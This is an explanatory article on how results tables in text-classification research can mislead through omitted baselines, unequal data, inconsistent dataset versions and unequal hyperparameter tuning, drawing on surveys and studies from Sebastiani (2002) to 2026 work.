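# Fair baseline comparison in tables of text-classification results

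## What a results table claims

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into categories from a fixed list. The list may have only two categories, as in an e-mail filter that separates junk from the rest, or thousands, as in a program that assigns subject headings to library books. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* (2002) defined the task as a yes-or-no decision for each document-category pair. The right answers form an unknown function, and a classifier is a program that approximates it. Each document belongs to exactly one category in single-label classification, but may belong to several or none in multi-label classification.

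Papers that introduce a new classifier usually present their main evidence in one table. Each row is a method, each column is a dataset, and each cell holds a score. One row is the proposed method, and the others are baselines, which are existing or simple methods to compare it with. Bold type marks the highest score in each column. Every score depends on a series of decisions, most of which do not appear in the table, so the results are more open to debate than they look.

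### From a labelled sentence to a cell

The sentence "a bad movie that happened to good actors" comes from Movie Reviews (MR), a collection of short extracts from film reviews. In a copy on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, its label is 0, for negative. A classifier receives the sentence without the label and has to output 0 or 1. A harder item is "As it turns out, you can go home again", which has the label 1, though a person who saw only those words could do little better than guess. Human experts also disagree fairly often about where a document belongs. Sebastiani gives the example of a news story about Clinton at Dizzy Gillespie's funeral, which an indexer might file under politics, jazz, both or neither. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target on most datasets.

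Before any training, researchers divide the labelled documents into training, validation and test sets, a division called the split. The classifier learns from the training set, and researchers compare settings on the validation set and measure the result on the test set. In the survey *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) used a split of the MR dataset with 7,108 training and 3,554 test sentences. Researchers usually take the validation set from the training documents. For their multi-label models, Scherp and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training documents, which on MR would be about 1,420 sentences.

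One row of the survey's main table is for RoBERTa-base. Like its predecessor BERT, RoBERTa is an encoder model, which is a pretrained language model that processes a whole text at once. Its developers pretrained it on large amounts of unlabelled text by having it predict masked words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the task's labelled documents, with a new output layer that produces the label.

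Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before fine-tuning starts. They include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights), the batch size (how many documents go into one step) and the number of epochs (passes through the training documents). Scherp and colleagues trained for 10 epochs. They searched by hand among learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and batch sizes from 4 to 128, and for RoBERTa they chose a learning rate of 0.00004 and a batch size of 32. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings researchers try for it, or the computing they use to try them. The standard procedure is to train the model with each setting, score each version on the validation documents and keep the best.

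Under Sebastiani's rule, researchers may use the test documents only after they have finished building the classifier, which includes choosing its hyperparameters. A researcher who tries twenty learning rates and reports the best test score has partly selected a setting that happened to suit those documents.

For single-label tasks the usual score is accuracy, the share of test documents that get the right label. The main alternative is the F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error over the classes. A run is one complete training and test with one set of hyperparameters and one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the documents, so a new seed gives a slightly different classifier and usually a slightly different score. Scherp and colleagues made five runs of RoBERTa on MR and reported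 a mean accuracy of 88.68, or about 3,152 of the 3,554 test sentences.

The 0.29 beside the mean is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores of single runs typically lie from their mean. A standard error instead measures how far an estimated score typically lies from the true value. If the seeds are the only source of uncertainty, the standard error for the mean of these five runs is 0.29 divided by the square root of five, or 0.13. That figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences.

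Not every cell reports a model that the authors trained. In in-context learning, a language model classifies a text from instructions and a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. There is no learning rate to choose, but the wording of the prompt and the selection of examples still allow a lot of tuning. In other cells, the authors copied the number from an earlier paper. Scherp and colleagues include a separate column for each number's provenance, which is either the authors' own run or a named earlier paper.

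### Two conclusions and three ways to be wrong

Suppose a paper's table lists a score of 85.7 on MR for fine-tuned BERT and 86.7, in bold, for a new method. The one-point gap is about 36 test sentences. Readers normally conclude that the new method is the better classifier, on new film reviews as well as those in the test set, and that the idea in the paper's title is the reason it is better.

Showing why one program beats another takes much more than showing that it does. An engineer who needs a film-review classifier this week may not care about the reason, but a researcher who wants to build on the idea does, because an improvement that came from something else will not carry over to the next model. The table supports the conclusion that the idea caused the improvement only if the two rows differ in nothing else that affects the score. The printed gap is roughly the sum of the effect of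 the idea, the effect of every other difference between the rows, chance, and mistakes. These terms can have opposite signs, so an unfair comparison can also hide a real improvement.

The simplest case is error, where the method would not reach the printed number under the procedure that the paper describes. A copying mistake, a bug in the scoring program, or test documents in the training data can cause this. Sebastiani wrote that including test documents in the training data would probably make the results "unrealistically good" and that the evaluation would have no scientific character. The error can be in either row. A baseline score that is one point too low helps the proposed method as much as a proposed score that is one point too high, and authors have less reason to look for the baseline error.

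The gap between the two numbers may also be noise, even if both are correct. BERT might then have scored higher with another seed or another 3,554 sentences from the same reviewers. A one-point gap can be much stronger evidence in one part of a table than in another. In the survey, the standard deviation over five runs is 0.10 for RoBERTa-base on R52, a set of news stories, and 2.11 for ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, on the medical abstracts of Ohsumed. One point is therefore ten standard deviations in the first case and less than half of one in the second.

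Finally, the gap may be real but have a cause other than the new idea. The researchers may have tried fifty settings for their own method and only one for BERT. They may have cleaned the text for only one row, trained one model on more documents, or computed the two scores by different rules. This failure is the hardest to detect from inside the experiment, because more runs and a larger test set only make the researchers surer that the gap exists. They would find it just as reliably if the new idea contributed nothing.

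### Early statements of the problem

In 2002 most experiments in text classification used one collection of Reuters news stories, and Sebastiani's survey gathered the published scores into a large table. The survey set three conditions for comparing scores from different experiments. The experiments had to use exactly the same collection, with the same documents and categories; the same split into training and test documents; and the same evaluation measure, with the same parameters, if any. Much of the published work did not meet these conditions.

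The Reuters collection existed in at least five popular versions, and the choice of version affected scores more than most choices of method did. One researcher reported breakeven points of 0.852 on one version and 0.690 on another for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a document by the labels of the most similar training documents. The breakeven point is the value at which precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) equals recall (the share of right labels that the classifier finds). In the version with the low score, 58% of the test documents had no label, so they counted as negative examples of every category and lowered the scores. A reader who compared the 0.690 with another method's 0.80 on the easier version would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

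Construe's builders reported a breakeven of 0.90 for their system of hand-written rules on a subset of the Reuters stories. Sebastiani ranked this result above those of even the best learned classifiers of the late 1990s. However, nobody had tested another classifier on that subset, and it was unclear whether the builders had drawn it at random or had a favourable one. The score may well have been correct, but it gave no reason to prefer hand-written rules to learned classifiers.

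The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Scherp and colleagues found accuracies up to 13 points apart for the same BERT model on the same dataset and split. Sebastiani's survey had accounted for such differences with "background conditions", which include preprocessing, parameter values and how careful the researchers were, for instance whether they tuned on the test set. Papers often didn't report these conditions. Sebastiani therefore considered direct comparisons the most reliable, because the same researchers test both classifiers on the same collection under the same conditions. Indirect comparisons, which link two experiments through a shared baseline, were considered much less reliable. Sebastiani also noted that few researchers had tested whether their differences were statistically significant, that is, larger than chance would easily produce.

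Running every row oneself removes many of these differences, but not the difference in effort, because the people running the baselines hope that the new method will win. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt list the failure to identify where a gain comes from as one of four bad habits in machine-learning papers. They argue that because reviewers reward technical novelty, authors stress new and complex models even when the improvement may have come from data preparation or extensive tuning. Authors often propose several changes at once without an ablation study, which involves removing the changes one at a time and measuring again. A single change may then account for the whole gain, while readers believe that they need them all.

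Their main example comes from language modelling, the task of predicting the words of a text. A series of papers had reported better and better scores and credited them to new network designs. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned the competing models on an equal footing, and the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. The published scores and the gaps between them were real, but the gains had come from better choices of hyperparameters, not from the new designs.

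Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately took their examples from well-established researchers. The examples show that the mistake happens in strong groups, but without a count they don't show how common it is. Lipton and Steinhardt were also cautious about ablation studies as a remedy, because they considered them neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method and thought they may require too much computing to be practical.

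### Five benchmarks

Much of the recent evidence on unfair comparisons in text classification comes from five single-label datasets, which Scherp and colleagues chose because so many papers use them. The dataset sizes below are the ones they reported. The last column uses division to convert a gap in accuracy into a number of documents.

| Benchmark | Texts and labels | Classes | Training documents | Test documents | Test documents per point of accuracy |
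|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to internet newsgroups, by group | 20 | 11,314 | 7,532 | 75 |
| R8 | Reuters news stories from 1987, by topic | 8 | 5,485 | 2,189 | 22 |
| R52 | Reuters news stories from 1987, by topic | 52 | 6,532 | 2,568 | 26 |
| Ohsumed | Abstracts of medical papers, by disease | 23 | 3,357 | 4,043 | 40 |
| Movie Reviews (MR) | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 7,108 | 3,554 | 36 |

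The five datasets differ in text length, difficulty and task as well as size. A newsgroup post is on average about 22 times as long as an MR sentence. Ohsumed covers 23 diseases and has fewer documents for training than for testing. Fine-tuned encoder models already label about 98% of R8 correctly, which leaves only about 40 to 45 news stories on which new methods can improve. MR is the only one of the five classified by opinion rather than topic. Word order matters more there, since "good" and "bad" can both appear in a sentence of either class.

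The same dataset name can refer to different documents, labels or splits. In Sebastiani's day, the Ohsumed collection used medical thesaurus terms as its categories, whereas the benchmark in the table has 23 disease classes and one label per abstract. With MR, the sentences are the same but the split varies. According to R Documentation's *v1.0 sentence polarity dataset*, Bo Pang and Lillian Lee introduced the data in 2005 with 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative items. Scherp and colleagues test on 3,554 of these 10,662 items, while another version on Hugging Face has 8,530 for training, 1,066 for validation and 1,066 for testing. A paper that uses the Hugging Face version can correctly label its column "MR", but its model may have had 1,422 more training sentences, and each percentage point of accuracy represents about 11 test sentences instead of about 36.

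## Which baselines get a row

A score in bold is the highest only among the methods chosen for the table, so a different list can produce a different winner. A table of results on Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, could list fastText, a quick classifier built on word vectors, with an accuracy of 57.70; TextGCN, a neural network that works on a graph of words and documents, with 56.32; and HeteGCN, a later network of the same kind, with 63.79. HeteGCN would then lead by six points. But a linear support vector machine (SVM), a method from the 1990s, scores 67.40 on the same documents, more than three points above HeteGCN.

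All four scores come from the survey by Scherp and colleagues. Every number in the shorter table would be correct, so checking them would not reveal the omission. Readers would notice it only if they already knew that SVMs do well on this dataset.

Omissions also spread from paper to paper, because the easiest way to build a results table is to copy the table of the method one hopes to beat and add a row. If the old table has no SVM, the new one won't have one either, and after a few papers the list of baselines looks like a convention. Scherp and colleagues found that recent papers largely ignore SVMs, logistic regression and simple neural networks, although these methods do consistently well across datasets.

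### Word counts against graphs

The survey first appeared in 2022, and its current revision covers methods published up to May 2026. Scherp and colleagues collected earlier surveys and comparison studies, then screened the main venues for language processing and artificial intelligence. They accepted a published score only if the paper used the standard split, the full set of classes and the same measure. They excluded more than 30 papers that used only other datasets, and others that merged or removed classes, drew their own split, didn't report the split, trained on fewer documents or added outside knowledge. They filled gaps in the literature by running the methods themselves, five times each. Most of the rows are still copied, so the survey is largely an indirect comparison, though it has strict selection rules.

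These are six of its rows, with accuracy in percent:

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83.70 | 93.33 | 90.65 | 61.14 | 76.28 |
| SVM, single words | 83.44 | 97.49 | 94.70 | 67.40 | 76.36 |
| SVM, up to three-word phrases | 83.39 | 97.21 | 93.85 | 69.30 | 77.35 |
| WideMLP | 84.20 | 97.08 | 93.67 | 66.06 | 76.32 |
| TextGCN | 80.88 | 94.00 | 89.39 | 56.32 | 74.60 |
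| BERT-base | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |

The first four methods take a "bag of words" as input, which records how often each word or phrase occurs in a document and ignores the order. TF-IDF weights these counts to favour words that few other documents contain. WideMLP is a plain neural network with one wide hidden layer. TextGCN builds a graph from similar information. Every word and document is a node, and links connect words that tend to occur together and connect each document to its words. The network then passes information along these links.

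Logistic regression beats TextGCN on four of the five datasets, by 1.3 to 4.8 points, and loses on R8 by 0.7. Both rows come from the paper that introduced HeteGCN, so this is a direct comparison. The single-word SVM beats TextGCN on all five, by 11 points on Ohsumed. It also beats logistic regression by four to six points on R8, R52 and Ohsumed. That is a large gap for two linear classifiers with such similar inputs, so logistic regression could probably have scored higher too.

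Scherp and colleagues explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a graph computed from a text cannot contain information that the text lacks. But a graph might still make that information easier to learn from a few thousand documents, so the theorem alone doesn't settle the matter. The scores are better evidence, and they are mixed. TextSSL, a newer graph method, scores higher than both SVMs on Ohsumed (70.59) and MR (79.74), but BERT-base scores higher than TextSSL on all five datasets. MHGAT, another graph method, has the highest score of any method on 20 Newsgroups (92.68). Scherp and colleagues could not verify that score because they found no source code and could not reach MHGAT's developers.

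Several recent graph methods contain a pretrained encoder, so their results need a baseline row for that encoder alone. ConTextING-RoBERTa, which combines a graph network with RoBERTa, scores 89.43 on MR. RoBERTa-base alone scores 88.68 on MR and beats the combination on the other four datasets. A table of only graph methods would make the combination look like a large advance, because a comparable graph method without RoBERTa scores 12 points lower on MR.

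The survey's multi-label results are similar. Fine-tuned language models usually score highest, and T5, which has a decoder as well as an encoder, is the best on most datasets. But on EconBiz, a collection of economics papers with 5,661 possible subject labels, the word-count method WideMLP nearly ties T5 for first place, scoring 45.38 against 45.63, while BERT-base scores 42.08. A table that left out word-count methods as obsolete would miss this result. In hierarchical classification, where the labels form a tree, extra networks that encode the tree rarely beat a good fine-tuned model.

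### When BERT drops out

Scherp and colleagues object in particular to the habit of omitting BERT once a paper has narrowly beaten it. Suppose one paper reports 86.6 for BERT on MR and 86.9 for its own method. A second paper treats 86.9 as the score to beat, omits BERT and reports 87.2. Its readers see a gain of 0.3 points over the best known method. They cannot see that the two new methods together have gained 0.6 points, or about 21 test sentences, over an ordinary model from 2018, or that simply replacing BERT with RoBERTa would have given 88.7.

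Without a BERT row, readers also have no way to check the results, because BERT is the baseline most of these papers share. If the first paper had undertuned BERT, the error would carry over to the second paper, and its readers could not detect it there. The survey therefore recommends including a fine-tuned encoder model in every study of text classification, and it argues against omitting simple methods such as an SVM or a plain neural network.

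### Putting the simple rows back

In *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification*, Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2019) reimplemented and tuned several neural classifiers, including the hierarchical attention network (HAN), which builds sentence representations from words and a document representation from sentences. They compared these models with a BiLSTM, a plain LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and with logistic regression and an SVM at default settings. The neural results are means over five seeds. Reuters and AAPD (a set of scientific abstracts) are multi-label topic tasks scored by micro-F1, which pools precision and recall over all decisions. On IMDB and Yelp 2014, the task is to predict a reviewer's rating, scored by accuracy.

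| Method | Reuters | AAPD | IMDB | Yelp 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 86.1 | 69.1 | 42.4 | 59.6 |
| HAN | 85.2 | 68.0 | 51.2 | 67.9 |
| BiLSTM | 84.9 | 69.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 |
| BiLSTM with regularization | 87.0 | 70.5 | 52.8 | 68.7 |

The SVM beats HAN on both topic datasets and trails it by more than eight points on both rating datasets. The survey's results follow the same pattern, with SVM and BERT close on news topics but about ten points apart on the film-review sentences of MR. Word counts are a strong baseline for topics but a weak one for opinions, so a single simple baseline does not suit every dataset in a table.

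Adhikari and colleagues emphasize the model in the last row, which is regularized by randomly switching off words and connections during training so that it does not depend on a few of them. HAN was not regularized this way, so the plain BiLSTM is the fairer comparison. It beats HAN by 0.5 to 1.6 points on three of the four datasets and loses by 0.3 on Reuters, so HAN's hierarchy seems to add little. However, HAN's developers had reported 70.5 on Yelp, which is higher than every row in the table. Adhikari and colleagues could not find the original split and could not tell whether the split or the implementation caused the difference. Their table has no BERT row, although BERT had come out the previous year, because they left pretrained transformers to future work.

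A baseline can also have a row and still get no attention. In 2022 Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published LexGLUE, a benchmark of legal texts, with results for an SVM and seven encoder models. On SCOTUS, a set of US Supreme Court opinions, the SVM had a micro-F1 of 78.2, compared with 76.6 for the best encoder and 68.3 for BERT. The table gave training times for the encoders but not for the SVM.

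Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Linear Classifier*, using the six classification datasets of LexGLUE. Their basic SVM trained in two seconds to four minutes on an ordinary processor, while their BERT runs, with a hyperparameter search, took three to 44 hours on four graphics processors. On ECtHR (A), a dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, BERT's published score was 71.2 and the basic SVM's was 64.0. Adjusting the SVM's decision threshold separately for each label added about half a minute of training and raised its score to 68.6, so more than half of BERT's apparent advantage came from comparing it with the weaker version of the baseline.

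The linear row also exposed a mistake in how BERT was run. Lin and colleagues first used BERT's default setup and got 61.9 on ECtHR (A), below the basic SVM. That setup reads only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and these documents are much longer. Chalkidis and colleagues had cut each document into 64 segments and combined the results, and Lin and colleagues reproduced their higher score with that method. Without the SVM row, a researcher could easily have accepted 61.9 as BERT's level and listed a new method above it. Long legal documents favour word counts because they give the SVM more words to count, so these gaps would not carry over to short texts.

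### Rows with unequal information

A table can contain every strong baseline and still mislead if the methods had access to different data. In the survey, GPT-3.5 scores 89.15 on MR with 32 labelled sentences in its prompt (16 per class), while BERT-base scores 86.61 after training on 7,108. On R8, BERT scores higher, with 98.03 against 91.58 for GPT-3.5. BERT's row is irrelevant to someone with 32 labelled sentences, because BERT would do much worse with so few. Someone with thousands of labels needs to know how well other methods would do with them. The survey cites a finding that 100 labels per class are sometimes enough for a fine-tuned model to overtake in-context learning.

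A method labelled "16-shot" may also use more data than the label suggests. The best MR score in the survey, 92.39, belongs to a GPT-3.5 system that searches the labelled training documents for those most similar to each test text and puts them in the prompt. Each prompt contains few examples, but the system needs the whole labelled collection to choose from and a RoBERTa model for the search. Scherp and colleagues note that a practitioner with these resources could fine-tune RoBERTa and use it directly. Rows also differ in how much computing they use. The highest Ohsumed score, 77.41, comes from an ensemble of seven fine-tuned Llama 2 models. The next best, 75.94, comes from a single DeBERTa encoder, and no result is listed for an ensemble of seven DeBERTa models.

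The original version of TextGCN, a graph method, is transductive, so it needs the test documents during training, though not their labels. The test documents are nodes in the graph, and the network can learn which words occur together in them. BERT, SVMs and other inductive methods use a test document only when they classify it. A transductive method also has to be retrained for every new batch of documents, which rules it out for uses such as e-mail filtering. When researchers adapted TextGCN and similar methods to train without the test documents, the scores dropped notably. Scherp and colleagues therefore list only inductive results, including the TextGCN row above. Mixing transductive and inductive results in one column gives the graph methods an advantage unrelated to their design.

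The most thorough study of unequal data, *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), concerns weak supervision, in which rules such as keyword lists label the training documents. These labels take little effort to produce but are often wrong, so researchers have built elaborate methods to learn from them. Zhu, Shen and colleagues noticed that these methods also relied on correct, hand-made labels, because their developers used a clean validation set to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. On AG News, a set of news stories, the clean validation set has 12,000 documents. A table that compares such a method only with others trained on weak labels omits an obvious baseline, a model trained on the clean labels.

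Zhu and colleagues added a row for fine-tuning directly on the cleanly labeled validation documents. They compared this baseline with five weakly supervised approaches on eight English datasets, four of them for text classification, using RoBERTa-base and five seeds per experiment. Direct fine-tuning beat every approach in almost all cases. When the researchers chose settings with weak validation labels instead of clean ones, the approaches barely improved on the keyword rules alone.

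Because thousands of clean labels are a lot, Zhu and colleagues also tested smaller numbers. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, beat training directly on the clean labels. With ten, direct training with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification datasets. The test was fair to the baseline because its hyperparameters and training length were fixed in advance, so it needed no extra labels for tuning. Fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the clean ones worked better still. Even with five clean labels per class, the elaborate methods barely beat this two-step baseline when given the same extra training. Zhu and colleagues recommend that authors report how many clean labels they used and include the two-step baseline whenever they used any. These results may not hold for languages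 without a strong pretrained model, or for weak labels that come from a language model rather than from rules.

Unequal input can also arise inside a model, as in research on probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses those activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text, and researchers hope each feature stands for a recognizable concept. If so, probes built on the features might need less data or generalize better. In an earlier report, such probes had a slight advantage on a single dataset.

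In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets against five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression, with ten hyperparameter settings for each kind. The sparse-autoencoder probes won only 2.2% of the time. These probes used only the last token of each text, whereas the earlier report had collected features from every token. When they collected features from all tokens on 60 of the datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added ordinary probes that could use all tokens, the win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on the missing baseline.

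The earlier report had an all-token baseline, but it took the maximum of each activation across the text, which Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly. The baseline that removed the wins learns which tokens to attend to. To guard against such effects, Kantamneni and colleagues recommend measuring how much a new method adds to a toolkit of ordinary probes, rather than checking which row is highest. They pick the best method from the toolkit on validation data, repeat the selection with the new method added, and compare the two test scores. A method that wins on a few datasets doesn't improve the test score if it is chosen on the wrong ones. With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked a sparse-autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly.

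### Baselines from 2026

Most of the language-model rows in the survey use GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or Llama 3, which are several generations old. Fine-tuned encoders are still hard to beat in newer comparisons when they have plenty of labels. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks of reviews, news and encyclopedia topics. The encoders, fine-tuned with three seeds each, match or outperform the prompted models.

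Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested a stronger model on more varied tasks. They replaced the predictors of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. On each paper's own split and measure, Jev without any labelled examples beat the paper's method or came within 0.5 points of it on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 test sets where the paper's method had trained on the paper's labels, and on all eight of the others. The researchers chose 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases, so the 12 of 46 is not an estimate for text classification in general.

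Where Jev lost, the most common identified cause was an annotation rule that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev's predictions followed the literal meaning of the name, so it assigned the label to 85 test posts, while the annotators had assigned it to 150. A trained model learns such rules from the labels, so part of its advantage comes from information about the annotation that the prompted model never received.

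Šuppa and Kopčan compared methods on 13 tasks where unaided Jev trailed the paper's method. They gave each one the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, and measured how much of the gap it closed. Fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa closed a median of 59%, and Jev with automatically optimized questions closed 72%. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model fine-tuned with LoRA, closed 97%. A table from late 2026 that lists RoBERTa as its only fine-tuned model may therefore omit the strongest baseline for small datasets.

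Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, also gave both methods the same data. On customer requests and legal clauses, Jev received the most similar labelled examples from a pool, and a small local classifier trained on the same pool. The local classifier trailed by 7.5 to 7.9 points with five labels per class and by about 2.5 points with 100. The local models were much smaller than those that did best in Šuppa and Kopčan's comparison, so the result is evidence against small classifiers rather than against fine-tuning.

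Even a study designed as a controlled comparison can have unequal rows. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) classified Reddit posts by the mental-health forum they came from. A leading commercial model given no training examples had an F1 of 0.846 for the anxiety class, and a fine-tuned encoder with 110 million parameters had 0.831. The encoder was trained on 29,558 posts, but a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter language model was trained on only 9,997. The models could also use a shortcut, since 69.3% of the anxiety posts contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When the researchers deleted such words, scores fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points. The commercial model lost the least, and the fine-tuned language model lost the most, more even than a word-count classifier. A small gap on the original text is therefore weak evidence of which model would better recognize anxiety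 in posts that don't name it.

Older methods can still come first. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) sorted articles for 15 systematic reviews of drug classes, where relevant articles are rare. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all possible decision thresholds. Language models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged just over 0.4 without examples and nearly 0.5 with them. Fine-tuned encoders averaged 0.5, as did naive Bayes, a simple word-probability method that Sebastiani ranked among the weakest learned classifiers in 2002. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, averaged 0.5 with default hyperparameters and 0.55, the highest score, after the researchers tuned them.

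## How tuning decides the ranking

The score of a baseline such as BERT-base depends partly on its hyperparameters, and therefore on how long someone searched for good ones. So a results table can list all the right baselines and still misrepresent them.

### One model, many scores

Scherp and colleagues collected the accuracies that different papers report for BERT-base on the same benchmarks, and added runs of their own at two learning rates. Seven of the resulting rows include a score for Ohsumed:

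| Learning rate | Who ran it | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000035 | Scherp and colleagues | 98.19 | 97.13 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| 0.00005 | Scherp and colleagues | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| 0.00005 | Another paper | – | 95.55 | 65.71 | – |
| 0.00002 | Another paper, with special preprocessing | 97.73 | 96.22 | 70.53 | 85.71 |
| 0.00001 | Another paper | 97.8 | 96.4 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
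| 0.00001 | Another paper | 97.26 | 96.26 | 68.74 | 85.88 |
| Not given | Another paper, with special preprocessing | 96.78 | 91.35 | 60.46 | 76.13 |

The highest and lowest Ohsumed scores are 13 points apart, which is about 530 of the 4,043 test abstracts. On MR, the gap is almost 11 points.

The paper behind the last row is also the survey's source for GLTC, a graph-based method that scores 71.82 on Ohsumed and 80.29 on MR. GLTC beats the BERT scores from the same paper by 11 points on Ohsumed and 4 on MR, but it trails the scores in the first row of the table by almost 2 points on Ohsumed and more than 6 on MR. Scherp and colleagues suspect that the low BERT scores come from poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as too high a learning rate. Readers can't confirm this from the paper, because it doesn't report the learning rate and its experiments also used altered input text.

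Scherp and colleagues varied the learning rate while keeping the preprocessing, batch size and tuning effort the same. Lowering BERT's rate from 0.00005 to 0.000035 raised its accuracy by 2.1 points on Ohsumed and 1.0 on R52, but by no more than 0.25 on the other three datasets. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, gained 2.6 points on Ohsumed when the rate went from 0.00005 to 0.000045. Each score is a mean over five runs, and DistilBERT's gain is about eight times its standard error, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain it. The effect is still surprisingly large for a 10% change in the rate. With only two rates per model, it is unclear whether DistilBERT is this sensitive across learning rates or just happened to do badly at one of the two.

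These runs show that the learning rate can move a score by two points, but not that it caused the 13-point range. Two rows in the table use the same rate of 0.00005 and still differ by almost six points on Ohsumed, so something else must cause that difference. Possible causes are preprocessing, batch size, software and the number of epochs.

The survey's main table lists BERT at 71.46 on Ohsumed, the lower of its two scores. Its other run, with a different learning rate, scored 73.54. Eight other methods in the table score between these two values, so they rank above BERT but would rank below it if the survey had used the higher score. One of them is DistilBERT, which the table lists at its better learning rate. DistilBERT leads BERT by 0.2 points in the table, but BERT leads by 1.9 when both use their better rate. Scherp and colleagues argue that BERT baselines are often undertuned, and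 their own table contains an example. Using BERT's higher score could also skew the ranking, however, because some of the other methods might improve with another learning rate. The survey also describes a validation set only for its multi-label models, so 73.54 may simply be the better of two test scores.

### Why more trials raise the best score

In each trial, a researcher trains a model with one combination of hyperparameters and scores it on the validation documents. The best score from many trials tends to be higher than the best from a few, even if the method is the same. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) derived how much higher it tends to be.

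Let V be the validation score of one randomly chosen setting. The best of n scores is at most v only if every one of them is at most v. Because the draws are independent, this happens with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, the best score is below v with probability P(V < v)ⁿ. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the probability that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is the sum of all possible scores, each multiplied by its probability:

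E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The true probabilities are unknown, but the trials provide estimates. Suppose four trials scored 60, 68, 70 and 72. A quarter of the scores are at most 60, half are at most 68, and so on. For n = 2, squaring these shares and subtracting the previous square from each gives weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is 69.9. The formula gives the plain mean, 67.5, for one trial and 70.8 for three. The curve comes from scores the researcher already has, so it requires no extra training.

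If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 3 trials is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 about 2.04. If a researcher tries 3 settings for the baseline and 30 for an equally good new method, the new method's best score will therefore be about 1.2 standard deviations higher on average. If the standard deviation between settings is one point, that gap is 1.2 points, or about 43 test sentences on MR.

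This head start carries over to the test set only to the extent that some settings produce better classifiers. An advantage that a setting has because it happens to suit the validation documents disappears on new ones. If the researcher compares settings on the test documents, the scores in the table include the whole head start, even the part due to chance.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measured overtuning, in which a search fits the validation data too closely, using classifiers such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Where overtuning occurred, it was about 30% smaller with five-fold cross-validation, which uses each part of the data for validation in turn, than with a single validation set. It was about 40% smaller with 5,000 examples than with 500. A long search is therefore most likely to give misleading results on small text datasets.

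The formula requires independent draws but not normally distributed scores. Draws are independent in a random search, where a program picks settings at random from a fixed range, but not in a search by hand, where a researcher looks at the last result before choosing the next setting. Scherp and colleagues searched by hand, as many researchers do, so nobody could calculate such a curve for their BERT row.

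### A different winner at each budget

Dodge, Card and colleagues applied the formula to logistic regression and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns to detect informative short sequences of words. Both methods sorted film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five grades, from very negative to very positive, and each was given 50 random trials. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, and the CNN did with more. A conventional table would report only each method's best result from the 50 trials, which would rank the CNN first. Someone with time for only five trials would be better off with logistic regression, especially as its scores also varied less.

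In a second experiment, Dodge, Card and colleagues measured the budget in hours instead of trials. They compared three ways to feed words into a sentiment classifier: fixed word vectors called GloVe, a pretrained language model called ELMo with its weights frozen, and ELMo with fine-tuning. An earlier study had found frozen ELMo better than fine-tuned ELMo. The new results matched that finding for budgets between about six hours and one day, but GloVe was best with less than two hours, and fine-tuned ELMo was best with ten days. A reader would therefore need to know the budget to apply the earlier finding. Papers rarely gave such information at the time. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a major language-processing conference in 2018, none reported everything that Dodge, Card and colleagues recommend.

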